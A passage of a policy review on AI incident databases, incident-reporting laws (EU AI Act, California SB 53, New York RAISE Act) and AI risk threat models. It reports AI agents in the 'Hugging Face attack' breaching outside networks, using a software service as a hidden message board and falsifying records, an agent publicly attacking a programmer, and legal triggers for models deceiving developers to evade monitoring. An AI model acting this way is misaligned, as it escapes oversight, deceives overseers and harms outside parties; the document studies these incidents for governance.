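The annotator marks each label as known or potential and links it to the passage that supports it. In a pilot with 41 incidents, annotators recorded an average of 3.8 failure causes per incident and marked 51 percent of all their labels as only potential. Readers can use these marks to separate evidence from conjecture, which they cannot do with a single main-cause label.

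However, the failure causes are all supposed to be technical. For the Tempe crash, an annotator could record that the software failed to generalise to pedestrians away from crosswalks, but not that Uber had stopped putting a second employee in each car. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* describes the taxonomy as covering "technological and process factors", but the taxonomy has no field for a management process. A few labels go beyond the model. "Unsafe Exposure or Access", for example, seems to describe a circumstance more than an error. It is the second most common known failure, after "Generalization Failure" (68 incidents).

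Pittaras and McGregor recognized that safe systems also depend on organisational processes, and they planned to add the perspectives of people who study governance and other fields. Until then, their procedure could reinforce its bias toward technical causes, because annotators use the labels on earlier incidents as a guide when labelling new ones.

Richards and colleagues attribute the emphasis to the aim of the database's founders, who wanted developers to learn from each other's failures, as the aviation industry does. They think this aim invites "an implicit emphasis on technical issues as the cause of failure". The aviation model can't be the whole explanation, because aviation investigators routinely report contributing factors. The database's intended readers may matter more. They were mainly engineers, product managers and risk officers, who can fix a product but have little influence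 over regulators.

### CSET's six mechanisms of harm

Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, uses the AI Incident Database to build a broader list for CSET. Three mechanisms are intentional:

- Harm by design: a developer builds a system to do harm, such as an app that makes sexual images of people without their consent.
- Misuse: a user does harm with a system built for something else.
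- Attacks: someone hacks or manipulates an AI system.

The other three are unintentional:

- AI failures: the system makes errors, malfunctions or produces biased results.
- Failures of human oversight: the people who supervise a system do not catch or overrule its errors.
- Integration harm: the system works as intended but does harm in the setting where someone deploys it.

Hoffmann calls all six categories mechanisms, but the last two consist largely of enabling conditions. In one example of failed oversight, a testing organisation used voice recognition to look for people who had taken English tests on behalf of immigrants to the UK. The software flagged 97 percent of the recordings as suspicious. Human reviewers still classified more than half of the flagged tests as invalid, and the government cancelled thousands of visas. In another example, US doctors had reason to defer to software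 that scores patients' risk of opioid misuse, because many states required them to consult it and some let police see the data without a warrant. Hoffmann found these legal pressures in public sources, so outsiders can sometimes identify remote conditions without access to a company's records.

To check that the categories worked on newer cases, Hoffmann classified 200 random incidents. AI failures contributed to 89 of them, more than any other mechanism. For another 48, there was too little information to tell harm by design from misuse. An incident can involve several mechanisms, so the analyst's choice of category affects what the counts suggest. Hoffmann gives at least eleven wrongful arrests as examples of AI failure because facial recognition software had matched the wrong person. They could equally be examples of failed oversight, since police officers decided to act on each match.

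A count of causes can also attribute most incidents to something other than the model and still identify few enabling conditions. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) found that problems with how people used AI caused most of 499 publicly reported incidents. News reports can therefore provide evidence of non-technical causes, but such a cause may not be an enabling condition. If a criminal uses AI to clone someone's voice for a scam, that use is part of the proximate mechanism, and easy access to voice-cloning software is the enabling condition.

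### One investigation in two databases

The Washington Post investigated US police forces that had wrongly arrested at least eight people after facial recognition software misidentified them. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 896* covers the investigation like this:

| Field | Content | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Alleged misuse of facial recognition by police, leading to wrongful arrests | Violations of investigative standards |
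| Description | Harm to at least eight people across the US | Misuse by police |
| Editors' notes | Individual cases, including Christopher Gatlin, who spent over 16 months in jail | Reliance on matches without enough corroboration |
| Developer, deployer, harmed parties, systems | Names or general descriptions | None |

The OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025) covers the same investigation but puts the software's error in the title. Its summary adds two conditions: police did not verify alibis, and limited disclosure requirements hid the full number of cases. Yet the OECD classifies the case as an AI incident on the grounds that the software's errors "directly caused the police to detain innocent people". "Directly" is hard to defend, because an officer had to decide to make each arrest.

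Explanations may be worded this way because they have to show that an AI system led to the harm, so they stress what the system did. They can also include what people did. In OECD's *Faulty AI Facial Recognition Leads to Wrongful Arrest in Detroit* (2025), the explanation for one article links the harm both to the wrong match and to police who relied on it without investigating further.

The AI Incident Database has no standard field that can record the unchecked alibis or the disclosure rules. Its editors cover withheld information in a separate entry, Incident 815, although the two problems are connected, since a defendant who doesn't know about a match can't challenge it. Another entry does mention an alibi, that of Kimberlee Williams, who spent about six months in jail on Maryland warrants. According to the American Civil Liberties Union, police failed to investigate evidence that she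 had been in Oklahoma. A fuller investigation would also examine why officers skipped such checks, for instance whether their departments had trained them or required other evidence before an arrest.

These entries therefore mostly do record conditions, but in their text rather than in their standard fields. A reader of Incident 896 learns that officers did not corroborate the matches, but someone who downloads the database and counts developers, deployers and harmed parties would miss this.

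### The OECD's reporting criteria

A better form could reduce this gap. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, set out 29 criteria for the OECD, seven of them mandatory. One mandatory question is how the AI system relates to the incident. The person filling in the form can choose several answers:

| Involvement | Answer | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
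| Direct | Direct cause | A malfunction or wrong output was the main reason for the incident |
| Direct | Contributing factor | The system played a secondary role |
| Direct | Failure to act | The system missed a problem that it should have handled |
| Indirect | Overreliance or intentional misuse | People trusted the system too much or used it to do harm |
| Indirect | Human error | Developers, operators or users made a mistake |
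| Indirect | Failure to comply with the law | The system worked as intended but broke legal rules |

For the wrongful arrests, someone could choose both "direct cause" for the false matches and "overreliance" for the missing corroboration. For Tempe, they could add operator error, which includes inadequate monitoring. Being able to record several causes is clearly better than having to pick a single main one.

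The term "contributing factor" has a narrower meaning here than in air accident reports. It refers to the AI system's secondary role, not the circumstances around it, so a person could choose it without identifying any enabling condition. Commercial pressure and weak regulation have no category of their own and would have to go under "other" or in the open text. Optional questions cover training data, the system's level of autonomy and interactions between several AI systems, but not the deployer's management.

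Perset and colleagues designed the form for anyone to use. They accept that authorities may need further guidelines to get information about causes from people with privileged access, something mandatory reporting could help with.

### Counts without a denominator

Even a complete list of conditions for every entry would not show which ones matter most. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a count of incidents mixes the scale of AI use, the frequency of harm per use, and the chance that someone reports the harm. In simplified form:

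recorded incidents = uses × harm per use × share of harms recorded

The last term can be very small. Before a harm enters a database, someone has to detect it, attribute it to AI, make a record of it and disclose it, and then the database has to pick up the report and the event has to fit its definition. If half of all harms passed each of these six stages, the database would contain only

(1/2)⁶ = 1/64 ≈ 1.6%

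of them. The real chances are unknown and vary widely. A chatbot that shocks English-speaking users is likely to get through, while a credit-scoring model that quietly penalizes certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English is not. The second is a standing condition, a continuing low-level harm across many people with no single event that marks its start or end.

Errors can go undetected even when people complain. Hoffmann describes software that Arkansas used to decide how many hours of home care people with disabilities received. Its errors affected more than 19 percent of them, but neither the state agency nor the vendor found the problem until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

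The record is also biased towards proximate mechanisms because a harm is included only if someone attributes it to AI. A wrongful arrest, for example, enters an AI database only if somebody knows that software suggested the suspect. Cases in which AI was a remote influence are more likely to be left out, so the high share of incidents with AI as the main cause may partly reflect how incidents are collected.

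To separate the three terms, Mengesha and colleagues start with a precise question about who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm counts and over what period. They then estimate exposure and harm separately and compare the trends. For chatbots, they asked how many conversations in which US users sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm led a chatbot to encourage these or fail to discourage them:

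| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Conversations in which users sought such support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Harmful responses per conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.56 times |

Matching entries rose sixfold while the estimated risk per conversation fell by almost half. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to other companies' chatbots and assume that the same share of users had such conversations each week. After allowing for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues gave a 59 percent chance that exposure had risen while harm per conversation had fallen. They counted undesired responses rather than injuries, so the figures don't show whether chatbots caused more or fewer suicides.

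Driverless cars are a better-documented case, because US regulators require companies to report crashes and the companies publish mileage. Reported crashes involving injury or property damage rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in the first year and 187 million in the second, partly from milestones announced by Waymo, which operates driverless taxis. In crashes per million miles:

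537 / 57 ≈ 9.4 in 2024

1,021 / 187 ≈ 5.5 in 2025

The number of crashes nearly doubled, but the crash rate per mile fell by about 42 percent. Without the mileage, someone could easily conclude that the cars had become more dangerous.

Knowing the exposure does not by itself make a comparison fair. Waymo accounted for 68 percent of the crash reports and about 49 percent of the industry's miles. Taken at face value, these shares mean that its cars crashed about 2.2 times as often per mile as other companies' cars:

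(0.68 / 0.49) / (0.32 / 0.51) ≈ 2.2

But the shares may cover different periods, and the risk of a crash per mile differs between a busy city and an empty highway. An analyst would need crash rates for similar roads before drawing any conclusions about Waymo's software.

To test whether an enabling condition matters, researchers also need to know how common it is where no harm occurs. Suppose that nine out of ten wrongful arrests after a false match happen in police departments with no rule requiring other evidence. If half of all facial recognition searches take place in such departments, arrests are nine times as frequent per search there, and the attributable fraction among those searches is:

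(9 − 1) / 9 ≈ 0.89

If nine out of ten searches happen there, the rate is the same with and without the rule, and the fraction is zero. The database entries would be the same in both cases, so incident databases can't confirm or refute the claim that changing conditions would prevent more harm. They can suggest which conditions to study, but researchers then need to find out how many searches each department runs and whether the departments differ in other ways.

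### The case against guessing

Pittaras and McGregor reasonably defend what databases leave out on the grounds that outsiders seldom know the exact causes of an AI incident. Early accounts can also mislead, as they did after the Tempe crash and the Claude intrusions. An editor who filled in a cause field too soon would have recorded a guess that later researchers might treat as fact. The AI Incident Database also requires any new taxonomy to preserve the integrity and objectivity of its records.

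Companies seldom supply the missing information themselves. Since 2023, the database's editors have tagged official responses from developers and deployers. Richards and colleagues found them for only 5.8 percent of new incidents, and for 48 of the 962 incidents they studied. Companies did not seem more likely to respond when their responsibility was known. Many incidents in which a large technology company had both developed and deployed the system drew few or no formal responses. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, mostly deepfakes, led to the strongest demands for new laws. When a company did acknowledge harm, organisations tended to get more substantial responses than individual users did. These patterns come from a small number of responses in a sample that journalists largely selected, so they may not hold for AI incidents in general.

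The defence is much weaker once an official investigation exists. Richards and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Macrae used public reports on the Tempe crash to identify 24 sources of risk, including structural, organisational and cultural ones. The editors could link Incident 4 to the NTSB's report without guessing.

The databases also don't avoid guesses consistently, because naming AI as the main cause of an incident requires a judgement about causes, often from the same few news reports. They should either drop the main-cause label or let editors also record, for example, that police reportedly failed to check an alibi.

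The AI Incident Database could add fields for access, supervision, management and regulation, and let editors mark each condition as known, potential or unknown. Researchers could then tell an incident with no reported lapse in supervision from one that nobody had investigated. The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy already uses the "known" and "potential" markers. CSET's annotators could choose "unknown" when they recorded causes within the AI system, and they did so for 22 of about 100 incidents.

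## What incident reporting laws require to be noticed

Unlike a voluntary database, a reporting law can require a company to disclose an event, but only if the event fits the law's definition of an incident. Three recent laws contain such definitions for AI: the European Union's AI Act, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

### Triggers in three laws

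Article 3(49) of the AI Act, which Sidhu and colleagues quote in full, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four harms:

- a person's death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

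The word "indirectly" covers cases where the AI was only one condition among several, so a wrongful arrest after a facial recognition match that nobody checked could qualify. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to report an incident once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one.

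Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows. Until the rules apply, the reporting duty probably binds very few companies. The Act's chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, has applied since August 2025.

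SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). It covers frontier models, which it defines by the amount of computing power used in training. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
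- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer or user loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to elicit such behavior do not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

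Accounts of the rule on stolen weights differ because SB 53 contains two definitions. The definition for reports to the state requires death or bodily injury. The one in the part on whistleblowers also covers property damage, but it only helps determine which employees are protected. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré et al., 2026) cites the wider definition. Under the reporting definition, a theft of weights would not by itself be reportable even if the thief used them to empty thousands of bank accounts.

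New York adopted the same four triggers. An earlier version of its bill set thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul's original proposal also copied California's 15-day deadline and required a report only when an incident had definitely happened. Legislators won a shorter deadline and a looser standard of proof, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

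| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | August 2026, but high-risk rules from December 2027 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Clock starts when the company | becomes aware of the incident | discovers the incident | determines or reasonably believes that one has occurred |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Shorter deadlines | 10 days for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 24 hours for imminent danger to life |
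| Reportable without physical or financial harm | Some infringements of rights | Deception of the developer | Deception of the developer |
| Investigation after the report | By the provider | None required | None required |

### What the reports say about causes

A report under SB 53 must contain the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the same information. Neither law requires a report to include causes, so a developer could comply by reporting that its model had attacked a company, without mentioning that nobody was monitoring the model. The claim that conditions go unrecorded is largely correct for these reports.

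California collects information about conditions in another way. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing their safeguards, cybersecurity and internal governance. They must also regularly summarize for the state any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. An official could compare an incident report with the framework, but the developer does not have to identify which of its measures failed. New York's new oversight office may ask for more, because it can use regulation to add follow-ups after an incident, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*.

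The RAISE Act also preserves a developer's right to argue that another person, entity or "factor" may be responsible for a harm. In New York, a developer could therefore cite an enabling condition in its legal defence without having mentioned it in its incident report.

The EU goes further and requires a provider, after reporting, to investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. The provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This protects the AI system as evidence, but not the staff messages or alert logs that would show why nobody intervened, which mattered at least as much in the Hugging Face attack.

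The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's requirements, covers the chain of events that led to an incident and its root causes. Both terms are broad enough to include an ignored warning or a missing monitor. The European Commission's reporting template starts with narrower questions. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it asks "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?", and leaves definitive root causes to the final report. A company that takes the first question literally will describe its model. Sidhu and colleagues also warn that open questions with little guidance may produce uninformative answers unless a formal investigation follows.

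### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tested how well reporting criteria work on real cases. They wrote eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response and arranged them as a flowchart:

1. Was AI a causal factor?
2. Is the incident within scope, or does an existing exemption, such as one for military uses, exclude it?
3. Did a model help with a weapon of mass destruction, did someone steal its weights, or did its developer lose control of it? If so, escalate immediately.
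4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, assess them together.
5. Has recognized harm occurred, and has it reached one of the top two of five levels of severity?
6. Does containing the incident require several countries to cooperate?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness in other systems or countries?

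An incident that needs international coordination is escalated. One that calls only for help or shared information is marked as an alert, and the rest are discarded. The results were:

| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | State-sponsored hacking with Claude Code; sexualized deepfakes made with Grok; psychological harm from chatbots; a Russian influence campaign; disinformation planted in AI training data |
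| Alert (2) | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; an agent that publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code |
| Discard (3) | An alleged ricin plot; military targeting in Gaza; a warning sign that OpenAI allegedly did not pass on |

The last discarded case is the most relevant to the charge of over-focus. OpenAI's systems had flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting, and the company allegedly did not alert the authorities. Gomez and colleagues designed their framework to catch neglected incidents, but they discarded this one at the first question because they considered the AI a possible means of detection and not part of the causal chain. A missed warning can still be an enabling condition, like Mill's absent sentinel. They had also considered the deployment environment as a criterion but dropped it because none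 of the fields they compared uses it for an initial decision.

The test is limited as evidence about the laws because Gomez and colleagues ran the ten incidents through their own framework. Their criticisms of the AI Act and SB 53 come mainly from comparing that framework with the legal texts. Other assessors might also have judged the incidents differently. Neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached the fourth level of severity in any single category, but once similar cases were grouped, both passed a gate that requires that level. That result depends heavily on how an assessor adds up many moderate harms.

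### Four patterns of under-detection

The comparison showed four patterns that could cause regulators to miss incidents. One is that most triggers require harm to have happened, even for events where waiting is dangerous. A developer might see its model help someone design a weapon but have no way to learn whether that person built it. Gomez and colleagues think a report should come before harm if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its result.

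One model is the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, which require countries to report any case of smallpox, SARS or a new human influenza, however few people are ill. The third criterion in the flowchart applies the same idea to AI. Such a rule gives investigators a chance to find enabling conditions while they can still be changed, though it doesn't require anyone to identify them.

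The laws also assess incidents one at a time. Thousands of people used xAI's chatbot Grok to create sexualized images of real people, including minors, without their consent. At the peak, Grok produced about 6,700 such images an hour. Gomez and colleagues estimate that each image might rate 2 or 3 out of 5 for severity, while the whole set would rate 4 or 5. No number of these images would meet SB 53's triggers, because its definition of catastrophic risk concerns mass casualties or large property losses from a single incident.

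The users did not coordinate, so anyone who looks at one image will find one user's misuse. What the images share is a product that produced them on request. In the notation used earlier for fires:

(user 1 or user 2 or user 3 or ...) and no effective safeguard

An effective safeguard prevents most of the images, whereas stopping one user prevents only that user's. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already requires banks and other financial firms to combine computer incidents that have the same root cause. To group incidents this way, firms have to look for the enabling condition behind many separate acts. Grouping would also help identify potentially harmful patterns early, which the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) sets as an aim of reporting.

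Grouping works only if someone can see enough of the cases. A developer sees its own users but not its competitors'. Investigators identified the Russian campaign through intelligence work, journalism and independent audits. Even pooled data from every AI company would not have revealed it.

The EU has since addressed the deepfakes with a ban instead of a reporting rule. From 2 December 2026, a company may not market a system if making such images is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable safeguards, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This makes a missing safeguard a breach in its own right, which shows that AI law is not limited to proximate mechanisms.

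The laws also use thresholds that are hard to apply or leave gaps. To decide whether an incident infringed obligations protecting fundamental rights, a company would have to list those obligations and work out what a breach of each would look like in its data. California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion are much clearer, but a breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users could fall below both. DORA falls between these approaches, with several measurable thresholds that include effects on more than 10 percent of users or 100,000 clients, disruption lasting over 24 hours, and losses above €100,000.

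The remaining pattern is the standing condition, where harm is already happening, unlike with a hazard, but there is no single event to report. The main example is psychological harm from chatbots. If this harm counts as an incident, it is reportable every day and the reports soon become meaningless, but if it is excluded, regulators never hear about it.

Financial regulators deal with fraud in a similar position. They expect some losses and act when losses exceed a set tolerance. For chatbots, the trigger would be an unusual change in the rate, severity or distribution of harm. Suppose that regulators started from OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.15 percent for possible suicidal planning or intent, and set the limit at 0.165 percent. A rise to 0.17 percent would require a report. With 800 million users, that is an increase of

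(0.0017 − 0.0015) × 800,000,000 = 160,000 people a week

even though no single conversation was an incident. Because a rise has an approximate date, investigators could check whether it followed a change to the model, such as the sycophantic update of April 2025. It would not prove that the model was responsible, since other events could have the same effect. A tolerance also accepts the existing level of harm as normal, which favors a company whose product was harmful from the start.

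No AI law uses tolerances yet, and regulators would first need common categories. OpenAI measures signs of psychosis, mania and suicidal planning, while Anthropic has measured how often conversations could severely disempower users, so their figures can't be combined. Even Gomez and colleagues describe OpenAI's figure of 0.07 percent as including suicidal thinking, although it covers only psychosis and mania. They propose agreeing on categories, then monitoring them continuously, and only then setting limits. Without common categories, each company will in effect choose its own baseline.

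### The Hugging Face attack under these laws

California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the nonprofit research organisation GovAI, treats this as evidence of a gap in the law.

The wording of SB 53 suggests why the officials reached that view. Losing control of the agents was not enough, because there were no known deaths or injuries. A cyberattack without human oversight can be part of a catastrophic risk, but the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. The trigger for deception comes closest, because some agents had falsified their records. But the known cases were small experiments, and the state would have had to conclude that they showed materially increased catastrophic risk.

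This outcome depended partly on luck. If the agents had entered a hospital's network and a patient had died, the same loss of control might have been reportable. The weaknesses at OpenAI, including the missing monitors and the warning that did not reach the right people, would have been the same.

Even if the attack had qualified for reporting, the reports would have come after it ended. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its agents on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, so New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on about 23 July and California's 15-day deadline on 4 August. A rule covering near misses could have applied on 27 June, when on-call staff found agents using a software service as a message board. A report within 72 hours would have reached a regulator by 30 June, eight days before the agents set up their new board. But a duty to report near misses helps only if the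 people who see them recognize them, and the staff had advised that the run need not stop.

OpenAI notified EU authorities, but according to GovAI, the EU's rules don't require an independent external investigation or the routine sharing of lessons with other developers. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't require such an investigation either. The outside researchers studied the agents at OpenAI's invitation, on terms that excluded the company's training, safeguards and response.

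GovAI makes seven proposals:

- require reports of near misses
- cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
- make it easier to establish which agent did what, and for whom
- specify which data developers must preserve
- test safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly
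- require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons

Independent investigation would do the most to get enabling conditions recorded, because an investigator with legal powers could examine a company's management as well as its model. Preserving data is nearly as important, since investigators can't study warnings that the company has deleted. A safe harbour would resemble the rule that keeps NTSB accident reports out of civil suits, but it could make it harder for victims to get compensation if it protected the underlying facts as well as the report.

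The EU already has some of the necessary powers. For the systems it supervises, the European AI Office can enter premises, question staff, order companies to keep data and appoint independent experts. But these powers are for finding out whether a company has broken the Act, so an investigation could overlook a condition that broke no rule. Similarly, Arizona's prosecutors had little reason to pursue Uber's decision to test with one person in the car.

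### How wide a trigger should be

Legislators had reasons for keeping the triggers narrow. When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, she objected that the original bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In Europe, DLA Piper (2025) reported broad industry criticism of vague or undefined terms in the definition of a serious incident. A company that cannot tell whether an event is reportable may report everything to be safe, or report nothing. The EU postponed its high-risk rules partly because delays in technical standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

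Narrow laws are also easier to pass. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. A California State Assembly analysis described SB 53 as much narrower and "very light-touch". New York's governor reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act unless legislators accepted changes, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

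Wide triggers can also overwhelm the people who read the reports. Suppose that an agency can investigate 50 reports a year. A narrow law brings in 40, of which 10 reveal a serious weakness, and the agency finds all 10. A wide law brings in 4,000, of which 100 reveal one. If the agency chooses 50 of these at random, it will find on average

50 × 100 / 4,000 = 1.25

The wide law captures ten times as many important cases, but the agency would have to select reports eight times better than chance just to match the narrow law. Grouping reports by root cause might achieve that, but only if the reports contain enough information about causes.

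The strongest argument against the current triggers is that a rule can be clear without waiting for harm. A trigger such as "an agent under test reached an outside system without permission" is easier to verify than an infringement of fundamental rights, and it would have covered both the Hugging Face attack and Claude's intrusions. The companies would have had to report both to a regulator, which could then have asked why the networks were open and who was watching. The rule would not have prevented either incident, because the companies discovered them only afterwards.

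## Threat models and risk taxonomies

Incident investigators work backwards from a harm, while people writing threat models work forwards and have to decide which event to start from. A threat model of an AI-assisted attack on a power grid can begin when a criminal asks a chatbot for help, or years earlier, when the grid's owners decide not to replace old equipment.

### Misuse, accident and structure

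In 2019, many writers divided AI risks into misuse, where someone uses AI to do harm, and accidents, where an AI system behaves in ways nobody intended. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) made an early version of the objection that such views focus too much on the last step in the causal chain. They tend to cover only the person who misused the technology or the system that went wrong, so the remedies, such as ethical guidelines for engineers and punishment for culpable individuals, also concern that step.

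Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) proposed adding a structural perspective to the usual division of AI risks into accidents and misuse. This perspective looks at how incentives and institutions shape the development and use of AI, and how AI changes the incentives people face. In their example of nuclear deterrence, better data analysis using AI might let one country find another's hidden missiles and submarines. The second country would then fear losing its ability to retaliate, which would give it a reason to strike first in a crisis. AI would have raised the risk of nuclear war even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

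Existing incentives affect how people build and use AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of the Tempe crash, writing that Uber's engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. The NTSB's report, published nine months later, supports only part of this account. The NTSB criticized Uber's safety culture, but the reasons it gave for limiting the brakes concerned safety and engineering, not competition. Even after a thorough investigation, it is hard to confirm that incentives caused an incident.

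The structural perspective assumes that changing one person's behavior would often leave the risk about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the analogy of an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post co-written by Whittlestone, warns against treating structural risk as a separate category. Any risk can have structural causes, including one that also involves malice or incompetence, so there is no definite answer to what share of AI risk is structural. A better question is how much changing incentives would reduce a particular risk, compared with other measures. The reductions from different measures need not add up to 100 percent, for the same reason that attributable fractions need not.

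### Risk factors and vulnerabilities

The philosopher Toby Ord defined a related idea, the existential risk factor, in 2020. An existential risk threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, for example through extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. As Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen explain in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), an existential risk factor is a situation or event that may not be such a risk itself but makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or leaves people less able to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which humanity could survive but which could lead countries to use nuclear weapons or develop new biological ones. In a causal diagram, arrows run from a risk factor to several different catastrophes.

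One way to measure a risk factor is to compare the total risk with and without it. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an existential catastrophe this century is 10 percent, but would be 8 percent if great-power war were impossible. Great-power war then contributes 2 percentage points. An analyst who lists risks by type of catastrophe would already count those 2 points under nuclear weapons or engineered pandemics, so adding the two kinds of figure together would count them twice.

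Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen apply the idea of an existential risk factor to AI that already existed in 2022. For instance, a belief that the US must beat China in AI could discourage cooperation, weaken safety precautions and increase spending on autonomous weapons. They say little about AI's benefits, so they show how AI could be a risk factor but not whether it raises existential risk on balance.

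Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, borrow a formula from disaster research:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

Here a hazard is an external source of danger, a narrower meaning than in work on AI incidents. A vulnerability is a weakness in society that makes people more likely to succumb to the hazard, and exposure is the point of contact between the two. An earthquake threatens a city only if the city lies in an earthquake zone and its buildings or institutions can't withstand the earthquake. Spectre and Meltdown, a pair of security flaws in widely used computer chips, are a digital example. If attackers used AI to exploit such a flaw, the attack would be the hazard, the flaw would be the vulnerability, and the exposure would depend on how many vital systems used the chips.

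Liu and colleagues also sort vulnerabilities by how they arise. Some are part of being human, such as the need for food and air. Others come from omission (nobody has built a defence), from negligence (the chip flaws), or from intention, as when an intelligence service keeps a software flaw secret in order to use it against rivals.

Halving any one of the formula's three terms halves the risk, so the formula alone gives no reason to prefer working on vulnerabilities. That preference needs a further argument, such as that one vulnerability makes many hazards worse or that it costs less to fix. Liu and colleagues also accept that vulnerability and exposure matter little for a few extreme hazards, such as a physics experiment that goes wrong and makes our part of space uninhabitable.

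### Accumulation and polycrisis

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive risk is an abrupt, large-scale event that could cause extinction or an unrecoverable decline. In one thought experiment, someone tells a superintelligent AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it takes over computers, factories and power stations to do so. In the causal diagram, effects spread from a single source to every part of society, and nothing slows them down.

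An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. The disruptions have many sources, each of which affects only a few parts of society at first, but their effects reinforce each other. In one imagined scenario, set in 2040, AI has automated many jobs, spread convincing fakes and made mass surveillance routine. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of information riot, and governments busy with their own crises fail to cooperate. The blackout triggers the collapse, but a society that had not already been weakened might have recovered from it.

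Kasirzadeh considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting effects, and replies that the complexity is an advantage because it shows what to monitor. This reply isn't convincing yet, because a model with enough interacting parts can fit almost any course of events, and Kasirzadeh leaves the critical thresholds for others to determine. The simulations she recommends could make the hypothesis easier to test.

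*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) makes three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, these harms will interact to make the total much worse than the sum of the parts, and the result will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. In this model, the harms interact mainly by damaging society's ability to respond. Several harms weaken that ability, which in turn makes all of them worse.

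Bales describes four ways this could happen. Inequality and unemployment could cause unrest that weakens the state. Responding to frequent attacks or accidents could use up resources, as Covid did in British hospitals. Wealthy people who can protect themselves might see little reason to act. Disinformation could make it harder to agree on what is wrong.

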